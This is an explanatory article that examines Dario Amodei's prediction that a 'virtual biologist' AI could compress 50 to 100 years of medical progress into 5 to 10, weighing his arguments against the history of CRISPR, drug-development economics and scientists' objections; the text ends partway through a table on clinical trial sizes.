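# Amodei's "virtual biologist": the claim that AI could direct biological research and compress a century of medical progress

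## What did Amodei claim AI would do in biology?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how the world might look if the development of AI goes well. The essay begins with biology and also covers poverty, government and work. Amodei predicted that AI would become a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does. Within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, he predicted, medicine would advance as far as human scientists alone would have taken it in 50 to 100 years.

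Amodei has done biological research himself. He worked on mass spectrometry, a way of identifying proteins by weighing their fragments, and built probes for studying small groups of neurons. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, recounts that he has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic in 2021.

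He also sells AI, which the essay addresses at the start. He had said little about AI's benefits until then, partly because AI companies that praise them "can come off like propagandists". He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear. He cautioned that all of it "could very easily be wrong" and suggested that a group of experts write a better version.

### Powerful AI, and when the clock starts

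The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. Amodei prefers that term to the more common "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and too close to science fiction. He describes powerful AI as having six properties.

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, biology among them. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
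- It has every means of working that a person at a computer has, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, give people instructions and direct experiments, with more skill than the most capable human.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
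- It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for itself.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated problems or collaborate, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

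Amodei summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speed figure on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, so it is less speculative than it looks. But it describes how fast they read and write, and he adds that the physical world may respond much more slowly.

In biology, an AI's ability to use a computer and control robots matters as much as its intelligence. A model that only answered questions, however well, could not order a reagent, or detect on day nine that an experiment had gone wrong and restart it.

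Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, but he set the timing aside to consider what would follow. If it came in 2026, he estimated that the predicted medical progress would arrive 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036. If powerful AI comes in 2035, the same prediction extends to 2045, and if it never comes, the prediction does not apply.

### The virtual biologist

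Many biologists had heard such promises before. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists had been bringing their methods into biology for some 30 years, and Amodei thinks they did well but didn't transform the field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, reduced some of the scepticism and earned its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Amodei says he still heard the complaint that AI may analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve the existing data, so poor data will still give poor results.

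Amodei concedes that biology has plenty of data but too little that is clear. His own protein measurements were noisy, and they did not show which type of cell or part of the cell a protein came from, or what stage of its cycle the cell was in. Better analysis cannot reliably recover these details if they were never recorded.

Amodei answers the complaint by comparing AI to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory. He thinks people who make the complaint wrongly picture AI as a statistician who receives a finished table. Principal investigators may do little bench work themselves. They decide what the laboratory studies, work out which experiment would settle the question and tell their graduate students to run it. They then judge whether to believe the results and what to try next, and if the measurements are too crude, they look for a better way to measure. Nearly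 all of this is thinking and giving instructions, so an AI without a body could do it. The AI could have its experiments carried out by laboratory robots it controls or by people.

An AI that only analyses data has to accept the protein table as it stands. A virtual biologist could address the shortage of good data by telling a technician to sort the tissue by cell type and measure again, or by devising a technique that records where in the cell each protein sits. Amodei means AI that can "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". He makes this point twice because, in his view, the most common misconception he meets is that AI would only analyse data.

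Amodei assumes much of this. He begins the passage with the condition that Anthropic's "core hypothesis about AI progress is correct", and his definition of powerful AI already includes the skill to direct experiments, so the virtual biologist follows from the definition. He describes what such an AI would do but offers little evidence that anyone can build one. His argument is about how much faster biology would move with millions of these scientists at work.

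### The predicted results

Amodei expects AI-enabled biology to make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made alone over the next 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He defends a tenfold speed-up, meaning 50 years of progress in five or 100 in ten, although a loose reading of the same ranges would allow anything from fivefold to twentyfold. Nobody can observe what biologists would have done without AI, so he suggests looking at what biologists achieved in the 20th century, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer.

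He then lists what he expects, warning that the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He offers it to show how radical a change he has in mind.

| Expected result | Figures and precedents he gives | What he thinks may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | The advances of the 20th century; mRNA vaccines, which scientists can adapt quickly to new targets | Fast-evolving strains, such as drug-resistant ones in hospitals; disease in places where poverty blocks access |
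| Elimination of most cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases; death rates already falling about 2% a year | Rare and difficult cancers |
| Prevention and cure of most genetic disease | Better embryo screening; a safer descendant of CRISPR | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Better measurement tools to find the cause, then perhaps quite simple interventions | Damage in people who already have it |
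| Better treatment of most other ailments, including diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease | Deaths from heart disease already down by more than 50%; GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes | No specific exceptions |
| "Biological freedom", meaning control over one's weight, appearance and reproduction | Seventy years of advances in birth control, fertility and weight management | Unequal access |
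| A doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century; some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% | Uncertainty, since 5 to 10 years may be too short to confirm it |

Amodei's cancer figures are not quite consistent. He reasons that a fall of 2% a year puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. A steady fall at that rate would cut the death rate by about 64% in 50 years and about 87% in 100, which fits "most", but a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. The trend he cites also covers deaths, not new cases. Reaching his 95% figure would therefore take more than speeding up the old trend tenfold. He names two possible additions: drugs that treat a cancer at its earliest stage, and treatment fitted to the genome of each patient's tumour, which is possible today but very expensive.

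The lifespan prediction has weaker support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century mostly because fewer people, especially children, died early. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, which is a different problem. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still relies on the trend because he thinks human science would probably have found some way to continue it.

The essay covers mental illness in a separate chapter. Amodei guesses that, within the same 5 to 10 years, researchers will understand conditions such as depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress and treat them very effectively, through some mix of drugs, genetics, finer measurement of neurons and behavioural therapy. He is less sure about conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric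 disease.

### The restatements of 2026

Amodei came back to the claim several times in 2026, and the condition about powerful AI came and went.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. The essay came out on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei repeated his six-part definition of powerful AI almost word for word and used it as the threshold for the dangers as well. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. This moved the earliest start from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and the 5 to 10 years of compressed progress counted from then would end between 2032 and 2038.

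By September, Amodei had dropped the condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", counting from the time of writing. The line appears near the top of an essay arguing mainly that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He may have been compressing his older view into half a sentence, and he linked to his earlier writing on the benefits, but a reader who did not follow the link would have come away with a different forecast.

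On 23 September, Amodei repeated the claim with a new condition while sharing the news that Claude had helped find an unfamiliar enzyme system, an early result from the biology laboratory that Anthropic introduced that day in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years. 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) included the condition, reporting that the goal sounds hard to reach but may be possible if AI can play a part in every stage of biomedical research and development. This condition concerns how widely people use AI, without specifying how capable it has to be. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), he had attached a similar condition in an earlier interview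 with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where the tenfold speed-up depended on AI working with leading scientists.

Amodei made the boldest version of the claim in a video for investors, which Anthropic released on 10 November as it prepared to sell shares to the public. He named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, compares the remark with the letter to investors from Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei. The letter is more cautious, describing AI as "potentially curing" a list of diseases that includes cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease but not mental illness, and giving no date in that sentence.

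EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* pointed out that the video differs from the 2024 essay in more than its starting date. The essay had a separate aim for each of the four diseases. Amodei expected some rare cancers to persist. He expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's, but warned that the damage in people who already had it might be very hard to undo. He promised better treatment for heart disease. His wording came close to the video's only on mental illness, where he disclaimed expertise. In the essay, he also hoped that today's children, once grown, would hear of disease as people now hear of scurvy or smallpox. In the video, he predicted that disease would become a relic and gave a deadline.

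The two versions are consistent if Amodei now expects powerful AI within a year or so, because "less than a decade" from 2026 would then fall inside his old window. His September essay gives some support for this reading, since he wrote there that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But he left this assumption about timing unstated, although it is the most uncertain part of the argument and investors had more reason than most to want it spelled out. The setting also drew ridicule. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, for example, wondered who wouldn't want to invest in a company that promises to cure cancer. Amodei's 2024 worry about sounding like a propagandist applies to the video with some force.

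Ten days later, Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* covered remarks Amodei made after Anthropic's shares began trading. In that account, he again made the claim conditional, saying that if AI became powerful enough and worked together with people, science and medicine could advance as far in ten years as they otherwise would in a hundred. He added that experiments and clinical trials would still take time, though AI could speed them up substantially, and that "at this point, all we have are early results".

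## Why does he expect a tenfold speed-up?

Amodei's method borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, where it means how much more a business would produce if it had one more unit of labour or land and nothing else changed. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He wants people to think about intelligence in the same way. Its marginal returns are how much faster a task goes when someone adds more or better thinking and all else stays the same. Where these returns are low, something else is the limiting factor, and extra intelligence makes little difference until that changes.

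He lists five things that could hold back progress once intelligence is plentiful.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Being cleverer might not help much, except in building a bigger accelerator sooner.
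- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors compound, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects most of these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, although it cannot get around physical laws. An AI could, for example, help to build the accelerator, or develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment.

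This puts him between two extreme views. The first is that powerful AI would improve itself, solve every problem almost at once and transform the world within days. He does expect AI to help build better AI, but thinks experiments and hardware would still take time. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add almost nothing. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

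Rejecting both extremes still leaves almost any speed-up possible. Amodei bases the tenfold figure on a separate argument about how biology has advanced in the past.

### The argument in three premises

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or intervening in living things, drives more than half of progress in biology.
2. Many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more.
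3. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

If all three are true, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

His examples of major discoveries include CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CAR-T and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire with light. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He thinks tools matter so much because they produce clear data and let researchers change one thing in a complicated cell and watch the result. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of scientific progress.

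Amodei's figures of one discovery a year and more than half of progress are impressions. He gives no year-by-year list of discoveries and no measure of progress, and another biologist could count differently. Genome sequencing, for instance, became cheap through a long series of improvements, which could count as one discovery or as ten.

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that more talent would bring ten times as many discoveries: the same few people make discoveries repeatedly, many discoveries could have been made years earlier, and many came from small projects. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, and its history is a useful test of all three reasons.

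### What the history of CRISPR shows

The most detailed account is Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), which draws on published papers, interviews and the rejection letters journals had sent the scientists. Lander had a conflict of interest, since he directed the Broad Institute, which was fighting a patent dispute over CRISPR. WBUR's *Heroes Of CRISPR* (2016) noted that his article set off a major backlash online. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gives much the same order of events up to 2012. The two accounts differ mainly over who deserves credit.

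| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of a gut bacterium |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica, in Spain, finds similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and then in 20 species |
| 2003–2005 | Mojica matches the DNA between the repeats to viruses and proposes that CRISPR is an immune system |
| 2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a food company, and their colleagues confirm this by experiment |
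| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that CRISPR attacks DNA and suggest using it to edit genes |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues report tracrRNA, a small molecule that the cutting protein Cas9 needs |
| 2012 | Two groups programme Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube |
| 2013 | Several groups report cutting or editing DNA in human cells |

Feng Zhang, who led one of the groups that edited human cells, fits the claim that the same people make these discoveries repeatedly. He had already helped develop optogenetics as a doctoral student and had adapted an earlier gene-editing tool for use in mammals. Skill could explain such a record, but so could the money, staff and collaborators that an early success brings, which make the next success easier.

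Most of the others had no such record. Lander credits a dozen or so scientists, many near the start of their careers. Rival groups also repeatedly made the same discoveries at about the same time. Three groups published evidence in 2005 that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses and other invaders, and the two groups that programmed Cas9 in 2012 submitted their papers two months apart. The timing of these discoveries therefore probably depended more on what the field already knew than on any one person's talent, though faster thinkers might still have reached each stage sooner.

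Amodei's strongest reason is the long delay between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing. He says biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. But in 1987 they had found only a repeated sequence with no known function. Mojica didn't link it to viruses until August 2003, when he repeated a search that had previously found nothing. It worked this time because the public DNA databases had grown. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, a review of the field, also attributes the long delay in understanding the sequence to a lack of genome sequences.

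Other tools were missing too. Researchers didn't find until the mid-1990s that cutting a mammal's DNA at a chosen spot made editing there far more likely, so before then they had much less reason to want a programmable way to cut DNA. Charpentier and Vogel found tracrRNA only after new sequencing machines let them catalogue a bacterium's RNA. The idea of using CRISPR to edit genes came quite quickly by comparison. Marraffini and Sontheimer suggested it three years after the first papers on its immune function, before anyone had all the parts.

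Sixteen of the 25 years had therefore passed before Mojica's search could succeed. If perfect thinking had eliminated the remaining nine, the discovery would have been about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is somewhat unfair to Amodei, because better thinkers might have sequenced the right viruses sooner, or paid attention in 1987 to a result that its discoverers made little of. An AI starting now would also have today's databases and machines, so it could immediately solve any puzzle for which the evidence already exists. Amodei thinks scientists could make many discoveries if they were better at connecting what biologists already know.

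Journals, rather than a lack of tools, caused part of the delay. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper on the immune system, and it took 18 months to appear. *Cell* rejected one of the 2012 papers without sending it to reviewers. Amodei seems right to count this lack of support as evidence that discoveries could come sooner, but more researchers would not necessarily have helped, because they would have sent more papers to the same editors.

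Hindsight also makes the delay look more avoidable than it was. Bacterial genomes contain many oddities, and nobody in 1987 could have known which of them would transform medicine. Lander's main lesson is that medical breakthroughs often have unpredictable origins. That may support Amodei's argument. Human scientists have to choose a few oddities to pursue, but millions of AI copies could pursue nearly all of them if there were enough laboratories.

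CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that came from small projects. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him. Other contributors worked for a maker of yogurt cultures and for a unit of the French defence ministry. These teams did rely on expensive resources that others had paid for, above all the public databases and the new sequencing machines. Small projects are also far more common than large ones, so they would produce many of the surprises even if each had a poor chance of success. Amodei doesn't compare success rates per project or per dollar, which he would need to do to show that ingenuity matters more than money.

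CRISPR's history supports the view that more intelligence would have led to the discovery sooner, but it gives no particular reason to expect a tenfold speed-up.

### The arithmetic

If the factor of ten is nevertheless right, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 major discoveries, which would have taken 50 to 100 years at the old rate of one a year. This calculation counts each major discovery as a full year of progress, although the first premise credits such discoveries with only somewhat more than half of progress. The table shows how much the result depends on the progress that comes from other work. Its assumptions are invented to show the range and are not estimates.

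| Assumption | Calculation | Speed-up | Progress in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress follows from the major discoveries | 10 × 1 | 10 times | 100 years |
| Half of progress speeds up tenfold, half stays the same, and the two add together | (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) | 5.5 times | 55 years |
| A tenth of the working time behind each advance cannot be shortened | 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10) | 5.3 times | 53 years |
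| Half of the working time behind each advance cannot be shortened | 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) | 1.8 times | 18 years |

The effect of speeding up half the work depends on how the two halves are related. If they are separate streams of progress, one can speed up while the other continues as before. If every advance requires both kinds of work, the slow part soon takes up nearly all the time, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double the overall speed. For a tenfold gain, no more than a tenth of the work could resist shortening, and at exactly a tenth, the rest would have to take no time at all.

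The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries, which is the claim Amodei defends least. This could mean that the rest becomes possible or that it happens soon afterwards, and he needs the second meaning. CRISPR gives some support for both readings. Thousands of laboratories were using it within three years of the first edits in human cells, but medical use took much longer. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* (Kansal, 2024) dates the first approval of a CRISPR treatment, for severe sickle cell disease, to November 2023 in Britain, 11 years after scientists had programmed Cas9 in a test tube.

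New tools may also depend on ordinary research. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that tools such as CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work. CRISPR depended on Mojica's years of cataloguing microbes, which would count as ordinary biology under Amodei's scheme. If such research doesn't speed up, the supply of new tools may eventually slow.

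### Why not a century in one year?

Amodei argues for a factor of ten but is very sceptical of a factor of a hundred, which would mean 100 years of biological progress in one year. He thinks too much would have to go right the first time, from animal experiments to the design of new microscopes. One obstacle is serial dependence, where scientists must make one discovery before they can start on the next. Another is that experiments take a certain time and need a certain number of repetitions to reveal things that nobody can work out by logic. Better-designed experiments could reduce the number of repetitions, but not to zero.

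Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd. That would average 100 to 200 years of progress per year, at least the rate he has just doubted. The two views are compatible if the limit is a delay before the first results. If a discovery needs four successive six-month rounds of experiments, no amount of intelligence could deliver it in one year, but a thousand teams, each working on a different discovery, could all finish in two.

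By the same reasoning, the most pessimistic row of the table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the slow work cannot be done in parallel. If it can, the slow work delays the results without reducing how many arrive each year. For example, if major discoveries rose from one a year to ten on the day powerful AI arrived, and each took a fixed time to benefit patients, then after that delay patients would begin to benefit from ten discoveries a year.

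- With a delay of one year, the next ten years bring 91 years' worth of benefits: one year from earlier human discoveries, then nine years at ten times the rate.
- With a delay of five years, they bring 55.
- With the 11 years that CRISPR took, they bring only 10, because nothing the AI discovered would have reached patients yet.

Amodei guesses that the delay would be about one year for a drug that works very well, which would barely weaken the tenfold claim. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on the length of this delay as on the AI's intelligence.

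Parallel work also requires discoveries that do not depend on one another. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent. In the case of CRISPR, Charpentier and Vogel found tracrRNA while cataloguing bacterial RNA, so that work could have happened alongside the rest. But four other steps came largely in sequence: confirming that CRISPR was an immune system, finding that it attacked DNA, programming it in a test tube and editing human cells. If each step needed at least a year of experiments, 5 to 10 years would fit only one or two such sequences back to back. Many sequences could run at once, but 1,000 years of human biology would presumably include some that are much longer. This makes the 1,000-year figure hard to believe, while 50 to 100 years is less demanding.

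### AlphaFold as proof of principle

Amodei's only working examples of AI doing this are Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. He calls their success a "proof of principle", but notes that each is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Researchers had been trying since the 1970s to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. According to Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 for AlphaFold2 and protein design*, the version of AlphaFold that DeepMind presented in 2020 has since predicted the shapes of virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified.

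AlphaFold is good evidence that the returns to intelligence can be very high for some problems in biology. Capable people had spent decades on careful physical modelling without solving protein structure prediction. AlphaFold also replaced many slow experiments with a quick calculation, so it shows that AI can sometimes remove a limiting factor instead of waiting for it. Amodei suggests that a general AI system could design more such specialised tools, which would multiply the effect.

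But protein structure was an unusually suitable problem. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on a large public archive of protein structures, which experimenters had built over decades, and anyone could check a prediction against a measured structure. Few questions in biology come with so much clean data and such a clear test. People also chose the problem, and AlphaFold designed no experiments. It only analysed data, which Amodei insists is too small a role for the virtual biologist.

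Knowing a protein's shape also leaves much of biology unsolved. McCarty points out that nobody can reliably predict whether a bacterium given a plant gene will make a working protein from it, so researchers have to try it and see. They also have to produce computer-designed proteins in living cells and test them.

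## What do scientists think would slow it down?

Most of the scientists who have answered Amodei expect AI to help biology, but they see slow experiments, poor measurements, misleading laboratory models, and long clinical trials as bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence. Amodei named most of these limits himself in 2024, so the dispute is largely about how soon AI could get around them.

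### Slow experiments and thin data

Amodei already counts slow experiments among his limiting factors, and says animal experiments can take months and human ones years. McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, gave figures for laboratory work in his November 2024 response. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires cloning DNA, which means copying a piece of it, inserting it into a loop of DNA and getting the loop into living cells. Each step takes between a few hours and a day, and the whole process can take a week. Then the cells have to grow. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, but a human cell divides about once a day. At those rates, one bacterium could become a million in seven hours, while one human cell would need nearly three weeks.

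Cost also limits how many ideas researchers can test. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has not fallen since 2020. A protein with 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. An AI could design 10,000 such proteins for very little, but the DNA to test them would cost about $3 million.

McCarty thinks researchers can speed much of this up. For example, they could switch to a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find a way to clone DNA without living cells. He says none of these improvements strictly needs AI, though AI would probably bring them sooner. Cloning delays are therefore a weak objection to the tenfold claim, especially because many laboratories can clone DNA at the same time.

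His point about measurement is more serious. Many biologists want to build a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough to replace a large share of experiments. But nobody has the data to train one, because most instruments record a single moment and a small fraction of the molecules present. Even *E. coli* has hundreds of genes whose function is unknown. The same genetic change can also have very different effects. When scientists deleted the important gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. McCarty concludes that better AI for biology first requires better measurements of how cells change over time.

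Greka, in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also expects AI to transform the search for treatments, but says it needs high-quality data on how human cells respond when disturbed. Existing data may not meet that need. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says drug researchers have piles of data but don't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can.

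Amodei expects AI to invent the missing instruments, though researchers were already making progress without it. One recent technique draws a tiny sample from a cell without killing it, so scientists can measure the same cell again later. But if the instruments have to come first, much of the 5 to 10 years could pass before AI has the data it needs for the harder diseases.

### Who does the bench work?

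Sam Rodriques runs FutureHouse, which builds AI for scientific research, so he has good reason to want automated laboratories. McCarty quotes his account of a project that kept failing in his laboratory at the Crick Institute in London. After six months, the team discovered that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket in a cell culture well was interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques argues that to find the cause, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. He expects people to stay closely involved until robots can do that.

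The example is a good argument for keeping people in laboratories, but a weaker one against using AI as a principal investigator. Amodei would point out that a virtual biologist could tell a person to look at the dish. It might also have suspected contamination in the first week and ordered a test. But it could only reason about what somebody had recorded or mentioned, which wouldn't include the state of every gasket.

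If people still do the bench work, the number of people available helps limit the pace of research. Carroll (2026) predicts in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail* that laboratories will automate one task at a time, starting with tests they run in very large numbers. Most laboratory work is made up of tasks that people do only occasionally, and Carroll expects robots to take these over at about the time they can do the work of plumbers and mechanics, or later. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody can yet build anything like the human hand. According to Transformer's article, robots are years, if not decades, away from being able to handle a wriggling mouse pup.

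To reach Amodei's figure with the same number of lab workers, AI would have to make each hour of bench work ten times as productive. Choosing better experiments and avoiding mistakes that waste six months would help, but a tenfold gain is a lot to expect from them. A machine-learning researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* says that drug developers rarely run short of interesting ideas and that testing each one is enormously expensive. More ideas would therefore help little unless they were also much better.

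### Laboratory models that mislead

Drug research has already had several huge gains in efficiency, but they did not make drugs cheaper to develop. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that chemists became perhaps 800 times as productive at making drug-like molecules in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards because computer chips had improved steadily under Moore's law while drug research got worse. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010.

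Scannell and Bosley suspect that laboratory models became worse at predicting what happens in people. These models are stand-ins for patients, such as a dish of cancer cells or a mouse with a version of the disease. They define a model's predictive validity as the correlation between drug candidates' scores in the model and their performance in patients. A correlation of 0 means the model is useless for choosing drugs, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many candidates.

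In a simplified model, candidates' scores in the laboratory and in patients both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average. If a company develops the candidate with the highest laboratory score, that candidate's expected score in patients is its laboratory score multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Correlation | Candidates tested | Expected laboratory score of the best | Expected score in patients |
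|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Testing ten times as many candidates finds one that scores only slightly higher, and half of that gain doesn't carry over to patients. A sufficiently better model achieves the same result with a tenth of the tests.

The history of antibiotics fits this. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers around the 1930s got more from testing a few hundred compounds in living animals than researchers around 2000 got from testing about ten million against isolated bacterial targets. Good models also tend to fall out of use once they succeed. Models of stomach acid led to such effective drugs that companies had little reason to look for more, while poor models of cancer stayed in use for decades because the disease remained unsolved.

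Millions of AI copies could repeat the mistake of relying on poor models, but on a larger scale. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with data from such models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He calls the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research preposterous.

Amodei replies that AI would develop animal models, cell models or simulations that better predict what will happen in people. This is a good reply, because Scannell's own work implies that even slightly better models would be very valuable. Hepatitis C is an encouraging precedent. Drugs that attack the virus directly became practical only after scientists got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells, which they could then use to test the drugs.

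It is hard to know which models are better. Companies test only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, and they choose those that did best in the models, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. The incentives are also poor. A company that pays for a better model reveals its drug target when it publishes early trial results, and competitors can then pursue the same target without having paid for the model. Academics get little credit for checking whether a mouse resembles a patient. AI could make this checking cheaper, but checking would still require results from people.

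Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to do more with it, including several he advises. But he expects the industry will have to reorganise to get the full benefit, and he borrows a comparison from David Shaywitz. When American factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt the factories around the new source of power. A similar delay would be far too long for Amodei's forecast to come true.

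There are signs that AI has modestly improved drug candidates' chances of success. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* cites a Goldman analysis of about 100 candidates developed with AI, which put their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with about 6% historically. At that rate, each success would require about 10 candidates instead of about 17. But Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, so the 10% estimate must depend partly on assumptions about the final stages of development.

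### Are trials slow because drugs barely work?

Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds needless delay to clinical trials, but he attributes most of their slowness to the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a very large trial can show whether it is worth taking. He argues that trials could be smaller and faster if AI produced drugs that worked much better.

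The statistics support him on size. Researchers commonly design a trial so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect. With two equal groups, the number of patients in each is then roughly

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect, the average difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so testing a drug with half the effect takes four times as many patients.

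A smaller trial fills faster, but patients still have to wait for the outcome. The table is based on an illustrative trial that recruits 20 patients a month and ends when the last one completes follow-up.

| Standardised effect | Patients per group | Recruitment | Total if the outcome takes 1 year | Total if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 months | 52 months | 100 months |
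| 0.5 | 64 | 6 months | 18 months | 66 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 months | 14.5 months | 62.5 months |

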